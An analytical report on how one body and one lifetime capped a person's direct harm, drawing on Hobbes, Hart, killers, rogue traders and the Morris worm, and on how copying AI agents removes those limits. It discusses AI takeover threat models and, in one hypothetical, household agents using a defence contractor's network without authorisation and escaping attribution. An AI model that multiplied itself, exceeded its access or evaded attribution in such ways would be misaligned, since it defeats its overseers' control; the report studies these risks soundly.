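# How one body and one lifetime limited the harm a person could do, and what could limit the total harm of copied AI agents

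## What does it mean that one body and one lifetime cap harm?

A person has one body, needs sleep, and can work for only a few decades. These facts limit how much damage any one person can do directly, and most rules about people are based on the assumption that these limits apply. AI agents, which are programs that use a trained AI model to take actions such as sending email, moving money or running code, do not share all of these limits. An operator can run many copies of the same model at once, at any hour, and start it again next year. This raises the question of how much total harm one source can now cause, and what else could limit it.

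Take a clerk who approves refunds for a shop. Suppose the shop lets her approve up to $500 at a time, and she can get through ten refunds an hour. If she turns dishonest, or simply misreads the refund policy, the worst she can do in an eight-hour day is $40,000. Now copy her a thousand times, with the same permissions and the same misreading. Every copy still keeps to the $500 rule and none works faster than she did, yet the worst case for the day is $40 million. (The figures are invented. Only the multiplication matters.)

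### The ceiling as a product

For a single person the claim is this:

direct harm ≤ harm per hour × active hours per year × active years × leverage

Harm per hour is the most damage the person could do in an hour with their own hands and ordinary permissions, measured in whatever unit suits the case, such as dollars, deaths or accounts broken into. Most people never come near this maximum. Active hours are the hours in a year when the person is awake and in a position to act. A forty-hour week gives about 2,000 of them, and the limit is 8,760, the number of hours in a year. Active years end with retirement, prison or death. Forty years at 2,000 hours each makes 80,000 hours, roughly one working life. Leverage is anything that makes one person's act do more than their own hands could. It equals 1 for someone with no help and rises with followers, machines, money or things that spread by themselves,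 such as a computer worm.

Leverage is the weak point in the formula. Biology and the calendar limit a person's hours and years, but nobody can state in advance a limit on leverage, and rulers and generals have had a great deal of it. A computer worm also keeps doing damage while its author sleeps and after its author dies, so its leverage has to include how long it runs as well as how far it spreads. One body and one lifetime therefore cap the harm a person does directly, but they cap the rest only to the extent that leverage stays low.

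Copying adds another factor, the number of bodies. The formula for a person could leave this out because it was always one. A thousand copies of the clerk running around the clock would work 8.76 million hours in a year, or about 110 working lives.

Employers, banks and courts built their rules around the limits on what one person can do, though nobody designed those limits as a safeguard. The shop's $500 rule, for example, caps the size of each approval but not the number of approvals, which depended on how fast the clerk could type and how long the day was. When software replaces the clerk, the $500 cap remains, but the clerk's limit on the number of approvals disappears.

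People use "an AI" to mean several different things, which have to be distinguished before anyone can count them. A model's *weights* are the stored numbers that define it after training, and anyone who has the file can copy them exactly. An *instance* is one running process of the model, with its own task and working memory. Instances that run from the same weights are *copies*, whether or not they share a task or communicate. An *agent* is an instance, or a tightly coupled set of instances, that acts to carry out a task, and its *principal* is the person or organisation it acts for. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work. The shop might hold one set of weights and be the principal of a thousand agents, and if those agents can start sub-agents, it may not know how many are running from hour to hour.

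*Aggregate harm* is the total harm done by all the instances together over a stated period. A *per-agent limit* is a ceiling on what one agent may do, spend or damage, however many agents there are. An *aggregate limit* is a ceiling on the total for all the agents in a defined group. If the shop allows each agent $40,000 in refunds a day, it has a per-agent limit, and it could refund up to $40,000 a day times the number of agents it runs. If it stops all refunds once they reach $100,000 for the day, it has an aggregate limit, and that ceiling holds for any number of agents. With one clerk the difference hardly showed, because a limit on her was also a limit on the total.

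### Hobbes and Hart on rough equality

Political writers noticed this limit long before computers, though they described it as a fact about power. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that people are roughly equal in body and mind. One man may be plainly stronger than another, but the weakest can still kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". On this view, one person's domination of others is limited because nobody is strong enough to be safe from everyone else, but nearly anyone can still do somebody grave harm.

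In an earlier chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes separates natural power, meaning outstanding faculties of body or mind, from instrumental power, such as riches, reputation and friends, which people use to acquire more. Servants and friends count as power because they are "strengths united", and the greatest human power combines the powers of most men, by their consent, in a single person or body. A ruler's leverage therefore depended on other people, each of whom could choose to withhold help. A thousand copies working for one principal are also strengths united, but nobody has to win them over one by one.

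In "Laws and Morals", chapter IX of *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart asks which rules any society must have if its members wish to survive. He bases his answer on five truisms about human beings and their world. One, which he calls "approximate equality", is that no individual is so much more powerful than others that he can dominate them, without co-operation, for more than a short period, because even "the strongest must sleep at times". In the formula, sleep limits the active hours, and Hart excludes leverage by specifying "without co-operation".

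Hart argues that people who are approximately equal need a system of mutual forbearance, because nobody can count on winning without one. Punishment also works only among approximate equals, because the supporters of law have to be stronger than the offenders. If some men were vastly more powerful than the rest, he argues, the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get, and the strong would keep an uneasy peace among themselves or fight. His example is states, which differ that much in strength. He holds that for centuries these disparities made organised sanctions between them impossible.

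Hart also insists that some people might have been immensely stronger than others and "better able to dispense with rest". He distinguishes truths like approximate equality from both definitions and ordinary statements of fact, because they hold only as long as human beings and the world they live in keep their salient features. The limit on one person's power is neither a law of nature, which would also cover AI agents, nor a rule that someone could extend to them. Any conclusion that relies on this limit, such as that an offender must eventually rest, therefore needs a new argument when the offender is software. Hart was not writing about machines, and his chapter does not show that AI agents would overpower the people and institutions meant to restrain them. Whether they would depends on what the agents can do and who else has them.

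### Imitating a person without the person's body

A recent argument that one kind of AI is safe also contains the assumption of one body. An *imitation learner* is an AI system trained to reproduce what a human would do in the same situation. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even a very advanced one would probably not cause human extinction. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few humans who did would accept the extinction of everyone else. An imitation learner that seized control and then let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation on both counts and easy to tell from a person, while training pushes the system to be hard to tell apart. On this argument, anyone who predicts catastrophe needs to explain carefully how the training fails.

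Most of the paper rebuts such stories. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, suggested that an imitator might learn the human habit of planning without its human limits, for instance by planning over an unlimited period when the person planned over a limited one. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that a system clever enough to take over the world should be clever enough to distinguish human plans from optimal ones. They also respond to the worry that an imitator might write itself into a story about a superintelligence and then act it out. They argue that human authors cannot write a plan that would really conquer the world, so a system imitating an author would not produce one either.

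These are reasonable replies to the objections they address. But Cohen and Hutter compare one imitator with one human, and they don't consider many imitators running at once. Imitation can copy a person's dispositions, such as what they would type next, how far ahead they plan and what they would refuse to do, but not their need for sleep, their single pair of hands or their limited lifespan, because those were never among the actions in the data. An operator could run a thousand perfect copies of the refund clerk, and nobody could tell a copy from the clerk in a single conversation.

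Copying weakens one half of the argument much more than the other. If the person imitated would recoil from human extinction, a thousand faithful copies presumably would too. But the fact that no human has ever gained total control is weaker evidence about copies, because it partly reflects what single humans were able to do. Copying also weakens the reply about the author, though less. A thousand copies of someone who cannot devise a plan for conquest may still fail to devise one, but groups of people routinely do things that no member could do alone.

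*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) contains an earlier, similar formal result about an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of the human demonstrator. The imitator takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the choice back to the human. As the models come to agree, it asks less often. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that would have been extremely unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time stays unlikely with the imitator acting, provided that the true model of the demonstrator remains in the set, which is very probable with suitable settings.

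The guarantee is loose. The bound is a fraction with the square of the number of steps in the numerator and roughly the cube of a logarithm in the denominator. Even with very easy settings (a single step, two possible actions, a prior probability of one half on the true model and a cut-off of 0.05 for which models count as plausible), the bound works out to less than 1 only when the demonstrator's own probability of causing the event is under about 10⁻⁴³. The bound loosens as the number of steps grows, and an imitator that runs faster or longer than a person takes more steps. Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses are that the true demonstrator must be among the models and that the cut-off is hard to choose.

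The theorem has a more basic limitation for copies, because it covers one stream of actions that replaces one demonstrator. Applying it to each copy separately implies nothing directly about their total harm. To apply it to all of them together, we would need to know which events are unlikely when the same person acts in a thousand places at once, and nobody has ever observed a person doing that.

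When Vasco Grilo (2024) posted an earlier version of Cohen and Hutter's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter called Matthew objected that no human has taken over the world because no human was able to, which leaves open what people would do if they could. He agreed that imitation learners are probably safe, but only because they lack enormous power, and he thought that weakness was a poor long-run guarantee of safety. Someone replied that there would arguably be many imitators, which should make it harder for any one of them to dominate the others.

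In a 2019 post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen asked whether imitations of people could achieve enough global coordination and "preventative policing" to stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He was optimistic because imitators could run much faster than a human thinks and "we could make very many of them". No person has ever policed the world alone, so the human record that the later safety argument relies on doesn't cover a workforce that could. A commenter on the post remarked that people are reasonably benign while they hold little power over others, but less reliably so once they hold a lot.

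Both views of large numbers can be right, depending on whom the imitators serve. Many imitators with different principals and different aims might check one another much as people do, which is the situation Hobbes and Hart had in mind. A thousand copies that serve one principal are closer to a very large staff. The reply in the forum thread depends on imitators having different principals and aims. It argues that a single imitator is unlikely to gain sudden control over all the others, because inventions have tended to spread across the wider economy. That would put imitators in many hands, but it would not stop any one principal from running a thousand copies.

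Not all of this carries over to the agents now in use. Cohen and Hutter exclude from their conclusion systems that reinforcement learning trains to be as competent as possible, especially those that plan over the long term, and they consider these systems a serious danger. In *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) class all current cutting-edge language models as reinforcement-learning agents that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model, and they argue that this constraint can become unreliable. Even a system that only imitates people lacks the limits of a human body, and these agents may lack human dispositions too.

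### Size, wish and detection

The product formula covers only how much harm someone could do, and leaves out whether they want to do it and how likely they are to be caught. Hart treated these separately. His truism of approximate equality concerns power. Limited altruism is the truism that men are neither devils bent on destruction nor angels who are never tempted. Limited understanding and strength of will is his reason why societies need an organisation to detect and punish offenders. Cohen and Hutter's argument relies on both power and desire. They note that no one has ever ruled the world, which is largely a matter of power, and that people are reluctant to see humanity die out, which is a matter of desire. Another commenter in the forum thread challenged only the point about desire, arguing that some people do want mass death and that a good imitation of such a person would reproduce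 that desire.

The size of the possible harm matters even when intentions are good, because the clerk who misreads the refund policy means no harm. It also depends partly on detection, since the loss grows until somebody notices. If a supervisor checks the books at the end of each day, one clerk making the worst possible mistakes can lose $40,000 before the check. If a thousand copies each made mistakes at that pace, the supervisor would have to notice within about 29 seconds to keep the loss to $40,000.

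## How much harm could one person do, and what held it down?

The refund clerk's working life of 80,000 hours was a round figure, and most real ones are shorter. People with jobs in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, worked an average of 1,736 hours in 2025, according to OECD data reported by Financial News (2026). JILPT's *Average annual hours actually worked per person in employment* (2026), from a Japanese labour research institute, lists 2024 averages of 1,331 hours for Germany, 1,796 for the United States and 2,193 for Mexico. The OECD warns in *Hours worked* that such figures are better suited to comparisons over time than between countries, because sources and methods differ.

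Eurostat estimates that a 15-year-old in the European Union in 2025 can expect to spend 37.5 years in the workforce, according to Euronews' *Where in the EU can people expect the longest working life* (2026). Multiplying the two averages gives about 65,000 hours for a career. That is close enough for this report, though probably a little high, since Eurostat's definition, as Outsourcing Today quotes it, includes years of unemployment. The calculation also mixes two groups of countries.

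Someone intent on harm could spend every waking hour on it. Sixteen hours a day for sixty adult years comes to about 350,000 hours, or a little over five careers, and even the most determined person could not work much longer than that.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that a person's deliberate behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so 10 bits are enough to pick one action out of 1,024.

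The method is to work out how many different actions a person could have taken in the time spent on a task, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist strikes the keys. An advanced typist manages 120 words a minute, which is about 10 characters a second. Each character of English carries only about 1 bit, because the text before it makes the next letter easy to guess, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second.

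Slow fingers do not seem to explain the limit, because people also take in information slowly when they don't have to move. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking, which separates perception from movement. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits at roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits per second, and the record holder for memorising binary digits managed about 5. Zheng and Meister also list higher rates, such as 28 to 45 bits per second for reading and 30 to 50 for recognising objects, so their figure of 10 is an order-of-magnitude estimate.

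Other estimates are similar. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) gives 13 bits per second for English conversation. This is lower than the 39 found in earlier work on speech because it accounts for how well listeners can predict a word from its context. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (2016), Wu, Dufford and colleagues varied how uncertain a stimulus was and how long people saw it. From people's errors, they estimated that cognitive control, the process that selects what the conscious mind deals with, has a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits per second.

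*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) recounts the main criticism of the figure, which comes from the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski. They object that the limit seems to apply only to deliberate thought, and they think most of the neurons in the brain and spinal cord are occupied with controlling movement without conscious thought. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that including the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate", though he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters more for a fist fight than for fraud. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) adds that the existing estimates all come from people using a natural body and a fixed interface, so they describe a person at a keyboard better than a person with some future device.

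A count of bits measures how much a person decides, but not how much harm each decision can do. For estimating harm, this matters more than the exact rate. At 10 bits per second, a 65,000-hour career amounts to about 290 megabytes of deliberate behaviour, which limits any harm that needs a new decision for each victim. A swindler who typed 120 words a minute and never stopped to read a reply could write about three million different 150-word letters in his career. But with a machine and a few keystrokes he could send one letter to three million addresses, and a decision to do something terrible once may take a single bit.

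### What each limit held down

The limits of a human body affect different factors in the product formula. Being in one place limits harm per hour, because a person can directly hurt only the people within reach. Doing one task at a time also limits harm per hour. When two tasks compete, people reliably delay the second, and Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another. They think this may be inherited from early animals, whose nervous systems steered them towards food, since an animal in one place can choose only one path at a time.

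Someone who sleeps eight hours a night has about 5,800 active hours a year. Hart pointed out that even the strongest person is vulnerable while asleep, which at eight hours a night is a third of every day.

Ageing and death limit how many years a person can be active, and death also destroys their skill. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in information at the human limit day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Nobody can hand that knowledge over at death, so whoever carries on the work has to learn it again at the same slow rate.

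Arrest can end a person's active years early, but only if somebody notices the harm, identifies who caused it and can reach them. It then works very well, because the police have only one body to find and hold.

### Harm done directly

Harold Shipman, a family doctor in England, murdered his patients for more than two decades. The Shipman Inquiry, led by the High Court judge Dame Janet Smith, first found that he had killed at least 215 of them over 24 years. The Health Foundation explains that the final report also covered his earlier years as a junior doctor. According to the summary held by The National Archives, Smith concluded that he killed about 250 patients between 1971 and 1998, of whom the Inquiry could positively identify 218. The evidence is unusually thorough for a case of this kind. Dyer reported in *Shipman murdered more than 200 patients, inquiry finds* that the Inquiry's first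 phase alone examined 888 cases and cleared Shipman of 604 of those deaths.

The higher total works out at about nine deaths a year. A doctor who works 1,700 hours a year has time to kill many more people than that, so lack of time can't have limited the number. The need to avoid notice more likely did, although this is an inference that the numbers alone can't establish. The Inquiry found that death registration, cremation certification and coroners' investigations had failed to deter or detect Shipman. When a Dr Reynolds raised concerns in 1998, a detective inspector decided they had no substance and closed the investigation on 17 April. According to the Inquiry's second report, Shipman killed three more patients before his arrest. A forged will, so crude that Smith thought it "made detection inevitable", eventually exposed him, and arresting that one man was enough to stop the killing.

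A single act can do comparable harm. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed it in the French Alps. All 144 passengers and 6 crew died, according to the *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) by the BEA, the French civil aviation investigator. The BEA found that the co-pilot was suffering from a severe mental disorder. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* reports that two weeks before the crash a physician had diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended psychiatric hospital treatment. The co-pilot, his doctors and the people close to him did not tell the authorities or the airline, so the BEA concluded that neither the authorities nor the airline could have kept him from flying that day.

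At Shipman's average rate, killing the other 149 people would have taken about sixteen years. Sleep and lifespan did not limit the co-pilot, and the prospect of arrest means little to someone who intends to die. Being in one place still limited him, because he could crash only the aircraft he was in. The harm was partly direct and partly a result of modest leverage, since an employer had trusted him with an airliner. It was limited mainly by how many people the aircraft carried.

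These are extreme cases, and attackers who act alone usually do far less harm. In *Understanding Lone Wolf Terrorism* (2012), the sociologist Ramón Spaaij counted 198 terrorist attacks by people acting alone in fifteen countries between 1968 and 2010. The attacks killed 123 people, or about 0.6 per attack. Some attacks are far deadlier than this average, and the year after Spaaij's data end, a man acting alone killed 77 people in Norway in one day. In *Deadlier in the U.S.?* (2017), Brian Phillips compared lone attackers with organised groups in fifteen developed countries and found that groups generally killed more people per attack, as one would expect if co-operation is a form of leverage. The United States was an exception. Phillips suggests that strong counterterrorism makes it hard for groups to organise there, so people who need no organisation become relatively more dangerous.

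Spaaij and Phillips count only attacks with a political or similar motive, so they leave out killers like Shipman. Still, the evidence is fairly consistent that people with unusual access, who escaped detection or did not care about being caught, have killed in the low hundreds.

### Followers, money and a worm

When one person has caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, other people have done the killing. *Victims of the Soviet Penal System in the Pre-War Years* (Getty, Rittersporn and Zemskov, 1993) gives archive figures of 681,692 executions in the Soviet Union in 1937 and 1938, more than 900 a day. Stalin approved the campaign and signed long lists of names, but he could not have carried out even one day of it alone. He needed officials to draw up the lists, police to make the arrests, panels to pass the sentences and men to carry them out, and he needed them all to keep doing it. Fear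 kept many of them at work, but he also needed people to create that fear.

Rogue traders had a bank's money instead of followers. Nick Leeson lost £827 million at Barings, a British merchant bank, and destroyed it in 1995. He could do so because the bank had put him in charge of both the trading and the records of the trading in its Singapore office, and because managers in London kept sending him cash. In 2008 Société Générale lost €4.9 billion when it unwound positions that Jérôme Kerviel had taken without permission. A French appeal court later cut the damages he owed the bank to €1 million, on the ground that its own weak controls had contributed to the loss. Neither man could have lost a thousandth of these sums out of his own pocket. The lever was the bank's credit, and it worked only while colleagues failed to look closely. (Software can have the same lever without a rogue trader,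 as the broker Knight Capital found in 2012.)

The Morris worm needed much less help. On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from one computer to another over the early internet. It reached about 6,000 of some 60,000 connected machines, by the usual estimate, which is not much better than a guess. Morris does not seem to have meant to damage anything. According to the appeal court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he designed the worm to check whether a machine already had a copy, and to install another anyway one time in seven in case an administrator had faked the answer. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine. Copies piled up until computers slowed or crashed, and dealing with the worm cost individual sites from $200 to more than $53,000. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend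 sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help.

Morris's worm needed only machines that other people had connected and that ran the same few flawed programs, so he could spread it without anyone obeying him or lending him anything. Stalin could have told his officials to stop, and Leeson's losses stopped growing once the positions were closed, but Morris had no way to recall the copies. Arresting him would not have removed the worm from any computer, because administrators had to do that themselves.

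### When rulers die

Rulers do harm through other people, who can continue it after the ruler dies. If lifespan limited political harm, the deaths of autocrats should noticeably reduce it.

*When Dictators Die* (Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz, 2016) covers 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2014. The regime survived in 92 per cent of the cases. Elites who owe their positions to a regime have good reason to agree on a successor quickly. This evidence suggests that a dictator's death usually leaves the police, the party and the army in place.

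But a regime can survive and still change what it does. In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken compared economic growth in the years before and after the deaths of 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy, so a change in growth afterwards is probably due to the change of leader. They found larger shifts than chance would produce. The effect came from autocracies, and it was strongest where the leader had faced few constraints. In *Hit or Miss?* (2009), the same economists compared assassinations of leaders with failed attempts, where luck often decided the outcome. After an autocrat was killed, a move to democracy was 13 percentage points more likely than after a failed attempt.

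It is hard to draw conclusions about harm from this evidence. Economic growth is a poor proxy for how many people a government kills, and the growth study measures whether leaders make a difference, for better or worse. A successor may be worse, though some leaders' deaths did bring relief. Within a month of Stalin's death in March 1953, his successors announced an amnesty that would free about 1.2 million prisoners. Overall, lifespan seems to have limited how long one person could direct a state, but it did not reliably limit the harm the state did afterward.

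### Was there ever a cap?

The cap held for direct harm, although one could reasonably object that its exceptions are so large that it was never much of a cap. Every case here with a toll far above the low hundreds needed followers, and the traders and the worm's author depended just as heavily on things outside their own bodies. Harm done through such outside means was limited only by how few people had them. Few people have ever run a state or had a bank's credit to gamble with, and in 1988 few could write a worm. If such means became easy to get, one would expect the harm that individuals can do to rise, even though human bodies stayed the same.

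In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) concludes that "we were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that anyone could instead have set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Governments could have tried to suppress the physics or confiscate the materials, but he expects that the secret would have got out and many cities would have been destroyed.

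His general hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from acting illegally, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

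Bostrom does not think one person could destroy civilisation even if nuclear weapons were easy to make. Building hundreds of bombs and getting them into hundreds of cities without being caught would still be formidably hard for someone who can only be in one place at a time. The danger comes from many people each being able to destroy a city. A small fraction would want to, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and Bostrom calls those who would do it even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". If 100 million people could each destroy one city, and one in a million of them would, the expected loss is 100 cities (these numbers are invented, like the clerk's). That total would be catastrophic even though each person stayed within the human limit.

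Bostrom contrasts this with a biological weapon that is harder to make but spreads from a single release and kills billions, so one small group would need to succeed only once. Leeson's losses and Morris's worm differ in the same way, on a far smaller scale. The number of people willing to act matters a great deal when each act does limited harm, but one act can be enough when its effects spread by themselves.

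Bostrom also imagines a worse version of global warming, in which a great many people each have an ordinary incentive to do something slightly damaging, and together their actions are devastating. Here too, limiting what any one person can do does not limit the total harm. For most of history the total stayed tolerable because few people had both the means and the wish to do great harm. Bostrom's examples show how technology could change what people are able to do, or make harmful acts attractive to ordinary people.

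### The part that other people played

Conscience, police and other people's refusal to help may have limited harm more than the body did. Nearly every adult is physically able to kill somebody, yet the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide* (2023) counted about 458,000 homicides in 2021, or roughly one for every 17,000 people alive. Physical limits cannot explain a rate that low. Most people do not want to kill anyone, and some who might want to are afraid of the consequences.

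Norms and policing mostly determine how many people attempt something terrible, and the body limits how much harm each of them can do alone. Medical ethics did not restrain Shipman, and for more than two decades neither did the authorities, but he could kill in only one town at a time. In the Germanwings case, information that might have kept the co-pilot on the ground never reached the people who could have acted on it, but the harm was limited to one aircraft.

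The two explanations are compatible, because policing depends on offenders' physical limits. A police force much smaller than the population can keep order only because few people offend at any one time and each offender has to sleep, travel and hide somewhere. It would need some other advantage against offenders who did none of those things.

Refusal is the restraint that applies most directly to rulers, because other people have to carry out their orders. One person's refusal can also lead others to refuse. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a stranger increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. When two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused first, only 4 of 40 did. Critics have since pointed out that many volunteers doubted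 the shocks were real, so the exact proportions deserve some caution.

Outside a laboratory, a ruler can often replace the person who refuses. In May 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general commanding China's 38th Group Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The army removed and later court-martialled him, and the 38th went into the city under other officers.

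## Which human limits does copying an AI remove?

The Chinese army could replace General Xu because it had other officers who had already spent decades learning to command. Training a leading AI model takes months and a lot of money, but it only has to be done once. After that, running another agent requires only the model's weights and enough spare computing power.

### From one file to many instances

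In 2024 Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which are 405 billion numbers that take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A fast data-centre link can move that much in under half a minute. If every machine with the file then sends it to one other, the number of machines with a copy doubles each round and can reach more than a million after twenty rounds.

The operator then loads the weights into the memory of AI chips. The weights don't change while the model runs, so one loaded set can serve many instances at once, each with its own working memory. The operator can therefore often start another instance without copying the file again, using only some spare memory and a share of the chips' time.

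Each instance then needs a task, which a person or an agent can assign. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined household in 2030 where someone taps "Yes" to an offer to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which test the network while others consult models from other companies. The paper also cites an existing model, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents on one complex task. A hundred sub-agents working for eight hours would put in 800 hours, or nearly half a year of one employee's time.

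The instances then run in parallel. Each can keep only a limited amount of text in its working memory, so a job too long for one instance needs successors. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains how this works. An always-on agent is asleep most of the time. When an event such as a scheduled timer wakes it, it does the work, saves information about what happened and goes back to sleep. The next event starts a new run from the saved information. A successor gets whatever its predecessor wrote down, including the mistakes, but not what the notes left out. The operator can also give the notes to a newer and more capable model.

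### The limits one by one

Being in one place confined Shipman to one town and the Germanwings co-pilot to one aircraft. It hardly confines an agent that works over a network, because a thousand instances can be logged in to a thousand systems at once. Arbel and colleagues point out that even a single conversation with a model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Copying removes this limit for anything a person could do from a keyboard. For everything else, an agent is more limited than a person because it has no hands and must control a machine or get somebody to help.

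Doing one task at a time is a limit that copying removes only for some kinds of work. Each instance still goes through its task more or less step by step, so extra instances help most when the work splits into independent pieces. Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the gain when only part of a job splits:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n)

Here p is the share of the work that can be split among instances, and n is the number of instances. If 90 per cent of a job can be split, a thousand instances finish it slightly less than ten times as fast as one, and adding more can never raise the speedup above ten. Sending fraudulent letters to a million people splits almost perfectly, while an elaborate crime in which each step depends on the result of the last splits badly. The Decoder applies the law to Anthropic's engineering, where human review of code has become the bottleneck.

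Software doesn't need sleep, so that limit disappears even for a single agent. An always-on agent that is "asleep" is only waiting for its next event. Opponents of a group of agents can't count on the nightly period of weakness that Hart describes, because the operator can keep some instances running while others wait.

Death is a more complicated case, because instances end all the time, usually when they finish a task. The skill remains in the weights and the details of the job remain in the notes, as long as somebody keeps the files and pays for the chips. Every new instance of Llama 3.1 starts with all 810 gigabytes of its weights, whereas a person's learning, less than 4 gigabytes in a century by Zheng and Meister's estimate, is lost at death. (This compares only what is inherited, since a gigabyte of weights isn't equivalent to a gigabyte of learning.) A developer can retire a model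 by deleting it, but if it has published the weights, it can't delete everybody else's copies.

Copying an AI removes the years it takes to train another worker with the same skills. In *The Duplicator*, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky borrows a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that turns one person into two. An ordinary clone would start life as a baby, but the copy has all the original's skills at once. Karnofsky argues that economic growth used to accelerate because more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The loop broke when richer people began to have fewer children. Instant copying could restore it, and he thinks an economy that now doubles every few decades might then double every year or month. His argument is mainly about productivity, but a workforce that can grow that fast could also do harm. If an operator needs skills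 that the model lacks, somebody may still have to train the model further or build a new one.

Police can still arrest the people AI agents act for, but they can't arrest an agent, because it has no body. Stopping one instance also leaves the others running. In a story by Arbel and colleagues, the FBI arrives at a household three months after its AI agents used a defence contractor's network without authorisation. By then some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody admits to owning the one that approved the decisive step. Arbel and colleagues call tying an AI's actions to a human principal "thin" identification, and they argue that the law can't hold anyone accountable without it.

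If investigators can link the agents to their operator, arresting that one person may stop thousands of agents, provided nobody else can restart them. Shutting down a single agent achieves little if the operator is unknown or lives where they can't be arrested. Large models are at least easier to deprive of computing power than the Morris worm was, because they need expensive chips, and the owner of the chips has a reason to notice who is using them.

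### How many instances could run?

In a 2022 essay, *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky estimated that whoever has the computing power to train the first human-level AI system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each. This is possible because training a model takes far more computation than running it for an hour or a day. For example, if training takes 10³⁰ operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second, the computation used for training could run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds. That is about 320 million years, or 320 million copies running for a year each. These inputs were guesses about a system that did not exist.

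The same reasoning gives a much smaller number for a real model. Developers train models on tokens, short pieces of text of about four characters each. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for every token, and running the model takes roughly two, so the computation used to train a model could run it on about three times as many tokens. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the same computation could run it on about 47 trillion. An instance that wrote 50 tokens a second without a break would write 1.6 billion in a year. The training computation could therefore run about 30,000 instances for a year, or 120,000 for three months.

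That estimate is rough, and it probably overstates the chips' efficiency, which tends to be lower when they generate text than when they train. It also describes a 2024 model, and most leading developers don't publish the figures needed to update it. The gap between 30,000 and several hundred million comes almost entirely from the size of the training run, since both calculations assume that running one copy takes a fairly similar amount of computing power.

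*From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, discusses how AI might develop from human-level systems to superintelligence, roughly meaning a system more capable than large organisations of people. One of the four possible pathways it describes involves large collectives of agents. According to BestHub's *DeepMind Report Maps Four Paths from AGI to Superintelligence (ASI)*, the report contrasts human brains, which nobody can replicate, with AI systems that operators could duplicate into millions of instances within hours. i-SCOOP describes one extreme form of collective in the report, a centralised group of similar instances that share memory and context. Copying the files within hours is plausible, but running millions of instances at once also requires enough chips for all of them, which the operator must already have or be able to rent.

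Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* The figure excludes agents on Anthropic's other internal platforms and all agents run by its customers.

### Nine careers a day

Thirty thousand agents running all day run for a total of 720,000 hours. A person who works 1,700 hours a year for 45 years works 76,500 hours, somewhat more than the average career of about 65,000. The agents therefore run for as many hours each day as about nine such people work in their whole careers, and in a year for as many as more than 3,400 such people do.

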